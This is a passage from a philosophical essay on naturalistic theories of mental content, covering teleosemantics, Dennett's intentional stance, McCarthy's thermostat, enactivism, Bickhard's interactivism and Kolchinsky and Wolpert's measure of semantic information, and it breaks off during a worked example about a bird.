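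On the etiological theory of function, which most supporters of this approach accept, a part's function is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved parts of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so a heart's function is to pump. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to representation. Roughly, a state is inaccurate if it fails to match the world in the way its function requires. In 1986 Dretske adopted a version of this view, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, whether or not it succeeds on a particular occasion.

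He tested the idea on certain ocean bacteria that cannot live with much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field as they swim. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims toward magnetic north goes down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. If someone carries it to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upward toward the north, its magnets will lead it up toward the surface, where the oxygen may kill it. Holding a bar magnet over a bacterium in the north can do the same. In both cases, the bacterium's state seems to be in error without anyone interpreting it.

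But Dretske saw that whether the magnet is wrong depends on what we take its function to be. If its function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, it is wrong both near a bar magnet and in the southern hemisphere. If it is to indicate the Earth's magnetic north, it is wrong near the bar magnet but accurate in the southern hemisphere, even though it leads the bacterium the wrong way there. If it is to indicate the direction of the local field, it is right in both cases. Natural selection doesn't obviously favor one of these descriptions, because the magnets led the bacteria to the mud by lining up with the field.

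Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can always learn new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signals that its state could be about instead. The bacterium has only one way to find the mud, so it does not meet this requirement. But the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to imply that a perceptual system an animal has from birth can never be in error. By 1988, Dretske required learning only for content that explains behavior.

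### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan looks at a state's effects rather than its causes. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The first beaver is the signal's producer and the others are its consumers. Diving has a function because it helped earlier beavers survive, but it helped only when there was danger. On Millikan's theory, the splash therefore means that there is danger. More generally, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to perform its function on the past occasions that mattered for selection. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, analyzes monkeys' alarm calls in the same way.

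This makes error easy to explain. A splash could mean danger to beavers even if most splashes were false alarms, because many unnecessary dives are worthwhile if a few dives save lives. Dretske's strict notion of information rules this out.

In the bacterium, the consumer is the machinery that makes it swim. Millikan points out that this machinery needs the magnet to point toward less oxygen, not toward any kind of north. So by her account the magnet is wrong in the southern hemisphere, even though it lines up with the field as well as ever. The consumer is only a mechanism that responds to the signal, so the theory does not need an inner reader.

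Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies Millikan's theory to the honeybee's dance. Suppose that two seconds of waggling straight up the comb sends the other bees 400 meters toward the sun. In the past, flights like this helped the colony when there was nectar at that place, so the dance means that there is nectar there. The success of the flights depended on many other conditions, including the strength of gravity, but Millikan leaves these out of the meaning because, unlike the nectar's location, they don't vary with the dance.

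Other conditions are harder to exclude. A snap doesn't help the frog if the fly carries a disease or if a crow is about to eat the frog. Critics have argued that Millikan's theory implies that the snap signal means something like "uninfected food, with no crow nearby".

### Fly, food, or small dark thing?

Even without the crow, there are at least three candidates for what the snap signal means. They differ about which snaps are mistakes.

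| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small beetle it can eat | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A moving pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Fodor used the frog to attack teleosemantics. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's natural habitat were flies. Snapping at flies would then have been just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection could not have favored one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping and thumping also always occurred together, but only the pumping helped, so we can still say that the heart is for pumping.

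That reply works for the heart but not entirely for the frog. The philosopher Karen Neander illustrates the remaining problem with an imaginary gene in antelopes. The gene changed the shape of their hemoglobin, so they took up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground and get better food. All of these effects contributed to the gene's selection. Similarly, the frog's ancestors got food by responding to small dark things, so the selection of the snap signal depended both on those things being small and dark and on their being food.

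Millikan holds that the frog's signal means food, because the frog's feeding system did its job only when the tongue brought back something nutritious. Neander holds that it means a small, dark, moving thing. In her view, a visual system has the function of going into certain states in response to certain causes. A frog's eyes can't respond to how nutritious something is, and selection can't have favored an ability that no frog had. She also rules out the pattern of light on the retina, because the frog's ancestors responded to the light as a means of responding to the thing that reflected it. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error, but frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do make errors when they try to catch hands and even their own legs.

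Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to press this disagreement. Kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things set off. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk into a group of them if we plant a red flag in the middle. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu see red and know nothing about snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise can't see that food is nutritious but may still represent it as something to eat.

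Neander's answer better explains how the frog's visual system picks out a target, while Millikan's better explains why the frog has such a system and why a diet of pellets would be a disaster. It isn't clear that anything else about the frog could make one of them right. Papineau thinks that content may be indeterminate in creatures whose beliefs are not separate from their desires, and Dennett sees no problem in such indeterminacy. The philosopher Frances Egan objects, in a comment on the Brains Blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as fine-grained and determinate as we normally assume mental representations to have. That seems right about the frog. But Millikan and Neander agree that snapping at the hand is a mistake even if nobody is watching, which gives the frog's state some content of its own, unlike the vending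 machine's states.

### Maps, and why almost anything could be one

Relations among the bee's dances match relations among the places, with a longer waggle for a more distant place. A road map works in much the same way. The theories so far make little use of this match, but some philosophers think that such structural correspondence is another basic ingredient of content.

Structural correspondence by itself is far too easy to find. Suppose we assign any four mugs to four towns along a road, and call two mugs "linked" if their towns are neighbors. The mugs now have the same structure as the towns. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we can choose the relation freely, any collection of things has any structure that its size allows, so Russell's view would leave us knowing little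 more than how many things there are. For the same reason, if structural correspondence were enough for content, the mugs would represent the towns and also any other four things. This closely resembles the problem of the rock that seemed to run a program.

Shea agrees that correspondence alone would make representation too common, so he requires that the system exploit the correspondence to perform a task. Artiga (2026) calls the general idea structuralism and defines it as the view that these mechanisms are clear cases of representation because of such use. The links between the mugs don't meet this requirement because they don't affect anything the mugs do.

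A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places also tend to be active together, and Shea argues that rats use this pattern to find their way. Suppose, to simplify, that a rat plans a route by letting activity spread from the cell for its nest to the cell for some food. If the cells for two places on the way are strongly connected, the rat will try to go directly from one place to the other. If a flood has cut that path, the rat will get stuck, and we can explain why by saying that its map was wrong. The relation between the cells affects where the rat goes, so it isn't something an observer made up.

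Using a spatial correspondence may still not be enough to make something a map. Camp (2021), in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, asks when it is enough. Neighboring places on a road map are next to each other on the paper, whereas the place cells for neighboring locations can be far apart in the brain. So place cells could represent distances without being a map in the ordinary sense. The answer to Newman's problem depends on whether the brain uses the relation between the cells.

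### Shea's task functions

Much now depends on what counts as a task. Evolution can explain a good deal, but it can't have selected directly for thoughts about recent things such as mortgages. Millikan therefore allows that new states can get their functions from older mechanisms. An octopus, for example, has mechanisms for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on a patch of sea floor that no octopus has ever seen, its new skin pattern has the function of hiding it there. Similarly, if babies have an evolved mechanism for recognizing individual faces, a baby's new brain state can have the function of tracking his father.

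Shea thinks this works only when the learning mechanism has a specific job. People can also learn the song of a loon, a water bird, through a general ability to find patterns in sounds. Evolution gave that ability no particular task concerning loons, so its evolutionary function is too general to determine whether the resulting state is about loons, one loon, or a pattern of sound.

Shea's alternative is the task function. The system must produce an outcome robustly, meaning from different starting points and despite some interference. There must also be an explanation of why it tends to produce that outcome. The explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive, which some philosophers think is the basis of all biological functions. Shea also includes intentional design, although he gives it a special status.

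He illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line. We can add some numbers. One internal state, r, varies with the robot's position in meters, and another, t, is fixed at 10. The robot subtracts one from the other:

δ = t − r

The result, δ, controls the wheels. At the 4-meter mark δ is 6, so the robot moves forward. At the 10-meter mark δ is 0 and it stops. If we move it somewhere else, it goes back to the 10-meter mark.

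So far the robot has a robust outcome, but there is no reason to call that outcome a success. Suppose that t used to change at random, so that the robot kept stopping at different places, until it happened to stop at a charging point and recharging fixed t. The robot now goes to the 10-meter mark because going there got it recharged, and this history gives it a task function. The state r correlates with both the robot's position and events in its sensors, but it is the correlation with position that explains how the robot gets to the charger. So r represents position. If dust on a sensor then adds 3 to every reading, the robot will stop at the 7-meter mark, where r is 10 and δ is 0. It will fail to reach the charger because r misrepresents its position.

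Shea thinks his theory has an advantage over Millikan's because it doesn't depend on finding a separate consumer for each state. Signals in a brain travel forward, backward and sideways among many areas, so it is often hard to say which part is the consumer. Shea's theory requires only internal states whose relations to the world explain how the whole system performs its task. But he doesn't apply it to conscious states or to ordinary beliefs and desires, so it doesn't cover an accountant's thought about a firm's debts.

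### Swampman

All these appeals to function make content depend on history, and Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to that. In the usual version of the story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman goes to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and Davidson's family notices no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. According to the etiological theory, the parts of his brain therefore have no functions, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs at all. Many people find this very hard to accept.

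Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of gas in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to measure gas, so it isn't failing to do its job, although we would be tempted to call it broken. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we attribute beliefs to Swampman. Millikan and Neander add that theories of content are about the real nature of thought, which intuitions may get wrong. Similarly, a liquid could look and taste exactly like water but not be water, because it isn't H2O.

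Neither reply explains why history should matter. We could predict Swampman's behavior as well as Davidson's, and his brain would cause it in the same way. Shea answers that we use content to explain success and failure, and that at first Swampman has neither. He imagines two monkeys that appear in a swamp by chance. One always reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to their right. When they first appear, we have no basis for saying that the second is doing anything wrong. That changes with time, because the first monkey gets grapes, which keep it alive and reinforce its way of reaching, while the second gets nothing by reaching as it does.

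On Shea's account, Swampman's states begin to have content soon after he starts to live and learn, whereas on standard teleosemantics, as Shea describes it, they would have none even after a long life. That makes Shea's theory much easier to believe, though it still implies that Swampman's first words mean nothing to him.

The story is most troubling if consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. Swampman can then have a sensation of red as soon as he appears. It presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which looks like content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious at all. Anyone who thinks he would be conscious has to either explain how he could have the sensation without the content or give up the claim that all content requires a history.

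Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget doubt more generally whether naturalistic theories explain aboutness, or intentionality. Piccinini answers in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* that such theories have made progress on error, learning and the causal role of content. He sees no separate problem of whether they are sufficient, since whatever explains intentionality must be sufficient for it. Mendelovici replied that this is true, but that we would first have to show that the theories explain ordinary cases, such as thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 or seeing a blue cup. She and Bourget argue that features such as the possibility of error can occur without intentionality.

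The bacterium's magnet can be wrong by a standard that no person supplied, but few people would say that the bacterium understands anything about oxygen. Teleological theories generally don't claim that it does. They try to explain where content comes from, not how anyone grasps it. They also have yet to explain some kinds of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sophisticated concepts as the most serious objection to these theories, but notes that no naturalistic theory makes clear how we think about democracy or quarks.

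### Can a designed function ground original content?

On Dretske's original theory, the 48 in the accountant's spreadsheet carries information about the numbers in cells A1 and B1, but not the information that the firm owes $48,000, because the accountant could have typed the wrong number. Fodor's test gives a similar result. Debts affect the cell only through the keyboard. If the keys stopped working, debts would no longer affect it, but if the accountant stopped typing in debts, the keys would still affect it. So on Fodor's theory, if the 48 means anything, it is about what someone typed. As for structural correspondence, the numbers match sheep as well as loans, and the spreadsheet itself doesn't use either correspondence.

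A spreadsheet has a function, which looks like a more promising source of content. Its designers made it to calculate, and if C1 showed 47 we would say it had gone wrong. But if that function depends on the designers' intentions, which already have content, then the content of the spreadsheet's states is derived from them. Shea draws the same conclusion. He counts designed functions as task functions because they explain behavior in much the same way as the others, but he sets them aside because they can't be the source of underived content. He also mentions a more direct route, in which database entries mean something just because a programmer intends them to, and this is how the 48 is connected with debts.

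A machine with a designer may still have content that isn't derived, and someone's thoughts may play a part in how a function arises. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. The parent smiles because of what they think and feel, yet making the parent smile becomes a function of the child's own behavior. The child claps now because clapping brought smiles before, and the clapping gets its function from that history rather than from any decision by the parent.

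The spreadsheet's formula, by contrast, stays the same until somebody edits it, even if a mistake in it bankrupts the firm. Routers do change their own tables, but mostly in response to what other routers announce, and they don't check whether packets reached the right place. Feedback does change a language model during training. Philosophers have applied theories of mental content to such models, although Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that theories of linguistic content are more suitable.

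Shea's robot is also an artifact. Its engineer arranged for recharging to fix the value of t, so someone could object that its function still comes from the engineer. But suppose the engineer expected it to settle by the window, and it found a charger by the door instead. If dust now makes it stop three meters short of the door, it has failed to do what its own history of recharging set it up to do, even though the engineer never intended it to go there. Selling the robot to somebody in Panama wouldn't change where it has to stop to recharge, whereas a change of owners did change what counted as a mistake for the vending machine.

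## Is there a fact about meaning beyond useful interpretation?

Dennett thinks there may be no right answer to whether the frog's snap signal means food or a small dark thing, and that the same is true of some human thoughts. On his view, having beliefs just is being a system whose behavior people could predict by treating it as having beliefs. If two interpretations predict the behavior equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

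### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could take the physical stance and calculate how every voltage in the machine will change, but this would take far too long. We could take the design stance, assume that the machine works as its makers intended, and get the move from its program. Or we could take the intentional stance and treat the computer as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its position, such as that its queen is under attack, and what it ought to want, which is to win. Then we predict that it will do what best achieves this, so it will probably move or defend the queen. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the program.

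The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) suggests that it may be better to think of a chess computer as designed to simulate a chess player. But to predict its moves that way, we would still have to ask what a chess player would believe and want.

Dennett counts something as a true believer if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in great quantity. The strategy fails on a dead bird. It works too easily on a lectern. We could say the lectern wants to stay where it is, but we could make the same prediction without mentioning wants. The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that the strategy predicts what a rational person would do, but people are often irrational. To predict that an accountant will make mistakes every Friday afternoon, for example, we need to know that she is tired then. Dennett can reply that we only recognize these as mistakes because most of what she does makes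 sense.

Dennett thinks we would miss a real pattern if we never treated anything as a believer, even if we could predict everything from physics. In a passage on a Lancaster University course page, *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who see a stock exchange as a mass of particles and can predict days ahead what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They can do this without treating anyone as a believer. But suppose an accountant wants to repay a loan, and can phone the bank, mail a check or walk to a branch. The Martians could calculate each of these movements, but they would not see that if the phone had been dead, she would have repaid the loan some other way.

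### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) applies similar ideas to a much simpler device, a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about other subjects or about its own beliefs, and he sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold".

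He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he is partly trying to provoke. But he doesn't think we can ascribe any beliefs we like. He wants a rule for which sentences a machine believes in each of its states. A good rule gives the machine fairly consistent beliefs, which change sensibly with new information and lead it to do what it believes will achieve its goals. It also ascribes as few beliefs as possible, so a stone gets none. If several rules are reasonably good, the machine believes only what they all ascribe to it.

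McCarthy compares this to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, and McCarthy can't decide whether it has the three beliefs above or two beliefs, one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He expects that more complicated systems won't have radically different interpretations that are equally good. Dennett is less confident of this, even for people.

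Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help people diagnose its faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. Similarly, a shared computer may fail to run someone's program because it "believes" he has used up his quota, and a technician can often check this while knowing little about the code.

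Searle found this ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes him recalling that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three. Searle's serious objection is that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. A theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats therefore sets too low a standard for belief, and fails to explain the difference it was supposed to explain.

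In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett, who agrees with much of Dennett's view, proposes a stricter condition for attributing beliefs. His "unity condition" allows us to explain behavior by beliefs and goals only if doing so unites cases that no single mechanism covers. Whenever a simple thermostat acts to keep a room at the right temperature, the same thing happens inside it; perhaps a metal strip bends and closes a switch. We can explain what the thermostat does by describing the strip, without mentioning beliefs. But an animal that wants food may dig for it, chase it or wait beside a hole, and these actions have little in common except that each is a sensible way of getting food.

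McCarthy points out that the same three beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. This is a reason to ascribe beliefs to thermostats as a group, but each thermostat still has a single mechanism, so none meets Bennett's condition.

### The two-bitser in Panama

Dennett's "two-bitser" is a coin detector that is moved from the United States to Panama. When exactly does its state Q stop meaning that a US quarter is present and start meaning that a quarter-balboa is?

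Suppose the device has accepted quarters for ten years, and nobody resets its counter from 1,435,792 before the move. When the first balboa drops in, the device goes into Q and the counter goes up by one. We can't tell by examining the device whether it has correctly detected a balboa or mistaken it for a quarter, because the Panamanian government could have ordered a physically identical device to detect balboas.

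Dennett agrees with Millikan that the answer depends on why the device is there. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, its first balboa counts as a success. If somebody shipped it there by mistake, Q means nothing the first time. Later occurrences of Q can mean that a balboa is there, once someone notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

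Most philosophers will accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett applies it to people too. Suppose Jones has often seen horses. Without his knowledge, we take him to a planet that instead has "schmorses", which only trained biologists with special equipment can tell from horses. When he sees his first schmorse, does he mistakenly believe that it is a horse, or correctly believe that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle and Dretske think there must be a fact about which belief he has, however hard it is to discover, while Dennett thinks there need not be one.

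His example of a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes is more convincing. All the glug they have encountered was methane. When we show them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, they call that glug too. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behavior shows whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of this general kind. Quite plausibly, there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. But they would certainly be mistaken if they called a rock glug, so the example shows only that the boundaries of a meaning can be indeterminate.

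### Survival machines

Dennett also argues that our own intentionality is derived. In his thought experiment, you want to see the year 2401 and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule. A fixed building couldn't move if someone decided to put a freeway through it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. You will be unconscious, so the robot must find energy, recognize danger and make its own plans. Other people may build such robots, so it must also judge when to cooperate with them. It will need to monitor its own states, and it will have opinions about what they mean. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you and its mission.

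If artifacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about things only because of your plan to survive. Richard Dawkins argued in 1976 that our bodies are survival machines for our genes. Our interests can also conflict with those of our genes, just as the robot's can conflict with yours. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is only derived, ours is too.

You had a purpose in building the robot, whereas genes and natural selection have no thoughts, and have purposes only in the "as-if" sense in which a dry lawn is thirsty. Dennett agrees that natural selection represents nothing, but he thinks this is an advantage, because if every meaning came from an earlier one, the series would never end unless it began in a process with no meanings of its own.

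But this changes the sense of "derived". A word gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts. If natural selection has no thoughts, ours don't get their meaning in that way, and their intentionality is original in the usual sense. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four conclusions that Dennett seems to want: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no original intentionality at all. The paper argues that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The conclusions are also in tension, because it is hard to see how we could have only one kind of intentionality if there is no distinction between the two.

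In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed the survival-machine idea as too radical, since nobody disputes the biology. But someone can accept the biology and still deny that our thoughts depend on natural selection for their meaning in the way words depend on speakers.

The argument is stronger against the view that no artifact could ever have original intentionality. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have it when it was first made. Dennett replied that if learning can give states a meaning, so can natural selection, which also works by trial and error. That seems right, and it makes it hard to maintain that living things can have original intentionality but machines can't.

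Dennett also thinks that if functions determine meaning, meaning can't be more precise than functions are. The panda's "thumb" used to be an ordinary wrist bone and is now used for gripping, but there was probably no particular day when gripping became its function. If a brain state's function changes as gradually, there may be no particular day when its meaning changes either.

### Egan's gloss and Brette's codes

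Frances Egan holds a related view about the representations that cognitive scientists find in the brain. One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of how we see edges. According to Marr, certain cells blur the image on the retina slightly and then measure how abruptly the brightness changes. In a simplified version, the brightness along a line is 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. For each point, we add the brightness of its two neighbors and subtract twice its own:

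third point: 2 + 8 − (2 × 2) = 6

fourth point: 2 + 8 − (2 × 8) = −6

The change from positive to negative shows that brightness changes sharply between the two points, usually at the edge of something.

On Egan's deflationary account, the real theory specifies which mathematical function the cells compute, how they compute it, and why this helps an animal in its normal environment. The statement that the cells represent edges is a gloss that theorists add to connect the mathematics with what they wanted to explain, which is how we see. In a world where most sharp changes in brightness came from shadows, the same cells would compute the same function, but we might say they represented shadows. The gloss also depends on our interests. We can say the frog's signal means food if we are studying how frogs feed, or a small dark thing if we are studying their eyes.

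Egan doesn't treat the mathematics as a gloss. But the adding circuit computes x + y under one labeling and x + y + 1 under another, so mathematical content may need an interpreter too. Shea might object that the link between the cells and edges explains why the animal doesn't walk into things. Egan's theory includes facts about the environment, so she can agree but still deny that this makes edges the one correct meaning.

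The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that many neural "codes" are meaningful to the experimenter but not to the brain. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second when an animal sees a bright vertical bar, and 20 times a second when the bar is tilted. An experimenter who always uses bright bars can work out the tilt from the firing rate, and may say that the cell encodes it. But a dim vertical bar might also make the cell fire 20 times a second. The experimenter can interpret the rate because they know how bright the bar is and which rates go with which angles, but the cells that receive the signal don't have this information.

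The brain might solve this problem by combining the cell's signal with signals from other cells that respond differently to brightness. This is a good reply, but it needs evidence that the brain does this and that the combined signal affects the animal's behavior. Brette thinks we should study these effects rather than what an observer could decode. His argument shows that experimenters can't establish the content of neural activity just by decoding it, though it doesn't show that the activity has no content.

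### Who interprets the interpreters?

*The Intentional Stance* points out that only a rational agent can take the intentional stance. Treating a bee as a believer is itself an intentional act. If the bee has beliefs only because we interpret it that way, and the same is true of us, then someone must interpret us. If other people do, someone must interpret them, and so on without end, unless we all interpret one another in a circle.

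This objection would be fatal if having beliefs required somebody to be interpreting you, but Dennett can say that no interpreter has to come first. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and similarly a creature can be predictable from the intentional stance even if nobody ever takes that stance toward it. We have beliefs even though the Martians don't notice them.

His explanation is still circular in another way. To describe the pattern that makes someone a believer, we have to say that she does what would be rational if she had certain beliefs and desires. We are then using the idea of belief to explain what belief is.

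*Consciousness as a Distributed Ponzi Scheme*, an online essay, accepts that belief, meaning, purpose and agency can only be defined in terms of one another. It compares them to money, which has value because people expect other people to value it. The essay claims that any attempt to define one of them in purely causal terms will secretly rely on another. For example, it says that teleosemantics can succeed only by treating natural selection as if it had goals. It argues that circular definitions are acceptable because the only alternatives are to stop at something unexplained or continue forever.

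The problem with the comparison is that the value of money, though circular, depends on people's minds, which are outside the circle. If the circle includes all beliefs and expectations, nothing outside it is left to support it. A better answer, from a commenter on the essay, is that a concept that helps us predict the world has picked out some structure that was there before we thought of it. This fits Dennett's reply about the Martians. It also means that there is a fact beyond useful interpretation, which is the pattern in what the creature does and would do. That pattern may still be too loose to determine whether the frog's signal means food or a small dark thing.

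### The bee and the spreadsheet

On this view, a bee differs from a spreadsheet in how much the intentional stance predicts. Suppose we say cell C1 believes the firm owes $48,000. Someone with that belief might look for a cheaper loan or cut spending. The cell does nothing except change when A1 or B1 changes, and we already knew that from the formula.

Attributing beliefs to a router is a little more useful. If we say that it believes port 3 leads to Chicago, we can predict where it will send packets for Chicago, and we may find a fault more quickly if they end up in Denver. But the belief doesn't help us predict anything the router does besides sending packets and exchanging routes.

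If we say that a bee believes there is nectar in a certain field and wants to collect it, we can predict that it will fly back there, may dance when it returns to the hive, and will eventually go elsewhere if the flowers run dry. One belief helps predict several kinds of behavior, so the bee comes closer to meeting Bennett's condition, though how close depends on how flexible its behavior is.

Dennett denies that there is any "magic moment" when a system becomes complex enough to be a real agent. His view also doesn't rank all systems on a single scale. The intentional stance predicts a great deal about how a chess computer plays, but this success doesn't extend beyond chess, since the computer doesn't respond to other events, such as a fire in the building.

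## Does meaning require a system that must keep itself going?

A fire would destroy a chess computer and might kill its human opponent, but only the person would try to escape. In 1979 Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that readers understand guilt and folly in a story because they care what kind of people they are and how their own lives go, and that a program without such concerns couldn't really read.

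A bacterium can die, and what it does affects whether it dies. Several theories try to explain meaning in terms of this stake, which is much smaller than human worries about guilt or folly. They hold, roughly, that a state means something to a system when the system's continued existence depends on it.

### Why sugar is food

According to the enactive approach, which Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to found, a living cell's surroundings matter to it because it has to keep making itself. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which holds in the molecules that the reactions need. A bacterium swims toward sugar, and the sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. In what enactivists call sense-making, a creature's need to keep itself going makes some things around it good for it and others bad, and the creature acts on the difference.

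Self-production alone is a coarse standard, since a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore argued in 2005 that sense-making also requires adaptivity, which means responding to worsening conditions while the cell is still alive. A bacterium does this when it changes direction as sugar gets scarcer.

This explains why sugar matters to the bacterium, but not what any particular state inside it means or how that state could be wrong. Many enactivists are willing to do without inner representations altogether.

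### An action that fails

Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, tries to explain representation from a similar starting point. He first argues that codes can't be the basic kind of representation, because a code such as Morse derives its content from the letters it stands for. If a symbol X were a code with nothing to derive its content from, we could say only that X stands for whatever X stands for. He also rejects correlation as a source of content, because the observer, not the frog, notices the correlation.

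Bickhard's theory, interactivism, begins with processes that keep themselves going. A flame is a simple example, because it produces the heat it needs to keep burning. But it can't do anything different when conditions change. Bickhard calls a system "recursively self-maintaining" if it has more than one way of keeping itself going and switches between them depending on its surroundings.

Suppose that one process in such a system ends in state A in some surroundings and in state B in others. This only sorts the surroundings, and Bickhard says that A doesn't yet represent anything. Suppose also that the system has a goal, and that A makes it try one strategy while B makes it try another. A then indicates that the first strategy will work here. If the system tries that strategy and gets none of the usual results, the indication was false. The failure is also a condition inside the system, so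 it can trigger a response, such as learning or a second attempt, without anyone outside comparing A with the world.

On this account, the frog's snap signal would indicate something like "snapping here will work", not that there is a fly or a small dark thing. If the frog spits out a pellet and is slower to snap at the next one, it has made use of its error. Bickhard also allows for a frog that swallows pellets all day, since a strategy can produce its usual result without satisfying the goal, and the frog will still be hungry.

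The signal of failure could itself be faulty. A damaged nerve, for example, might make the frog spit out a good fly. Bickhard then needs a standard by which spitting it out was a mistake, and adding another error detector wouldn't supply one, because that detector could be faulty too. He takes the standard from his account of function, in which a process has a function if its effects make the pattern it belongs to more likely to continue existing. He prefers this to relying only on a history of natural selection, partly because the first thing to have a function can't have got it from ancestors with functions.

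### Scrambling the world

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert turn the idea that persistence matters into a measurement. They divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, and start with the joint probabilities p(x₀, y₀) of their states at time 0. They ask how well the system is doing at a later time τ.

For this they need a viability function, V, which measures how far the system still exists. Their main choice is the negative of its entropy:

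V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

This is because very few of the possible arrangements of a living thing's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is that possible arrangements outnumber living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. If a cell's atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the cell is almost certainly dead. But a system can also have low entropy without being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also allow V to be the probability that the system is in one of its viable states, if we can say which states those are.

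Next they scramble the information. They keep the same systems and the same environments, with the same frequencies, but match them up at random:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

Then they let everything run until time τ under the same laws as before. The value of information is the viability that the scrambling costs:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare a rock, a hurricane and a bird. If we swap rocks between fields, they will be no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information in a rock has almost no value. A hurricane is more like a living thing, because it depends on a constant flow of energy from warm water to cold air. But if we move it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it will be doing about as well an hour later. If we move a bird that remembers where it hid food to the wrong forest, it will be more likely to die within the year, because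 its memories are useless there.

A full scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not which part. To find out, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scramblings. A function φ sorts the possible environments into groups. The scrambling keeps each system matched to the right group but mixes up the matches within the group:

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

Among all the partial scramblings that leave viability exactly as it was, they choose the one that preserves the least information. What is left is the amount of semantic information, S. They also define two other quantities:

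semantic efficiency = S / I(X₀;Y₀)

semantic content of state x₀ = p̂(y₀ | x₀) under that scrambling

The efficiency is the share of the system's information that matters to its persistence. The content of a state is what remains of its information about the environment after removing everything that makes no difference to that persistence.

### A bird with three bits

In this example, the viability measure is the probability of survival. A bird has stored food at one of four equally likely sites and remembers which, so its memory holds 2 bits about the food. It also remembers whether the flowers by a distant stream were blue or white, which is 1 more bit, unrelated to the food. The bird has time to search only one site. It survives with probability 0.9 if it searches the right one and 0.1 if it doesn't.

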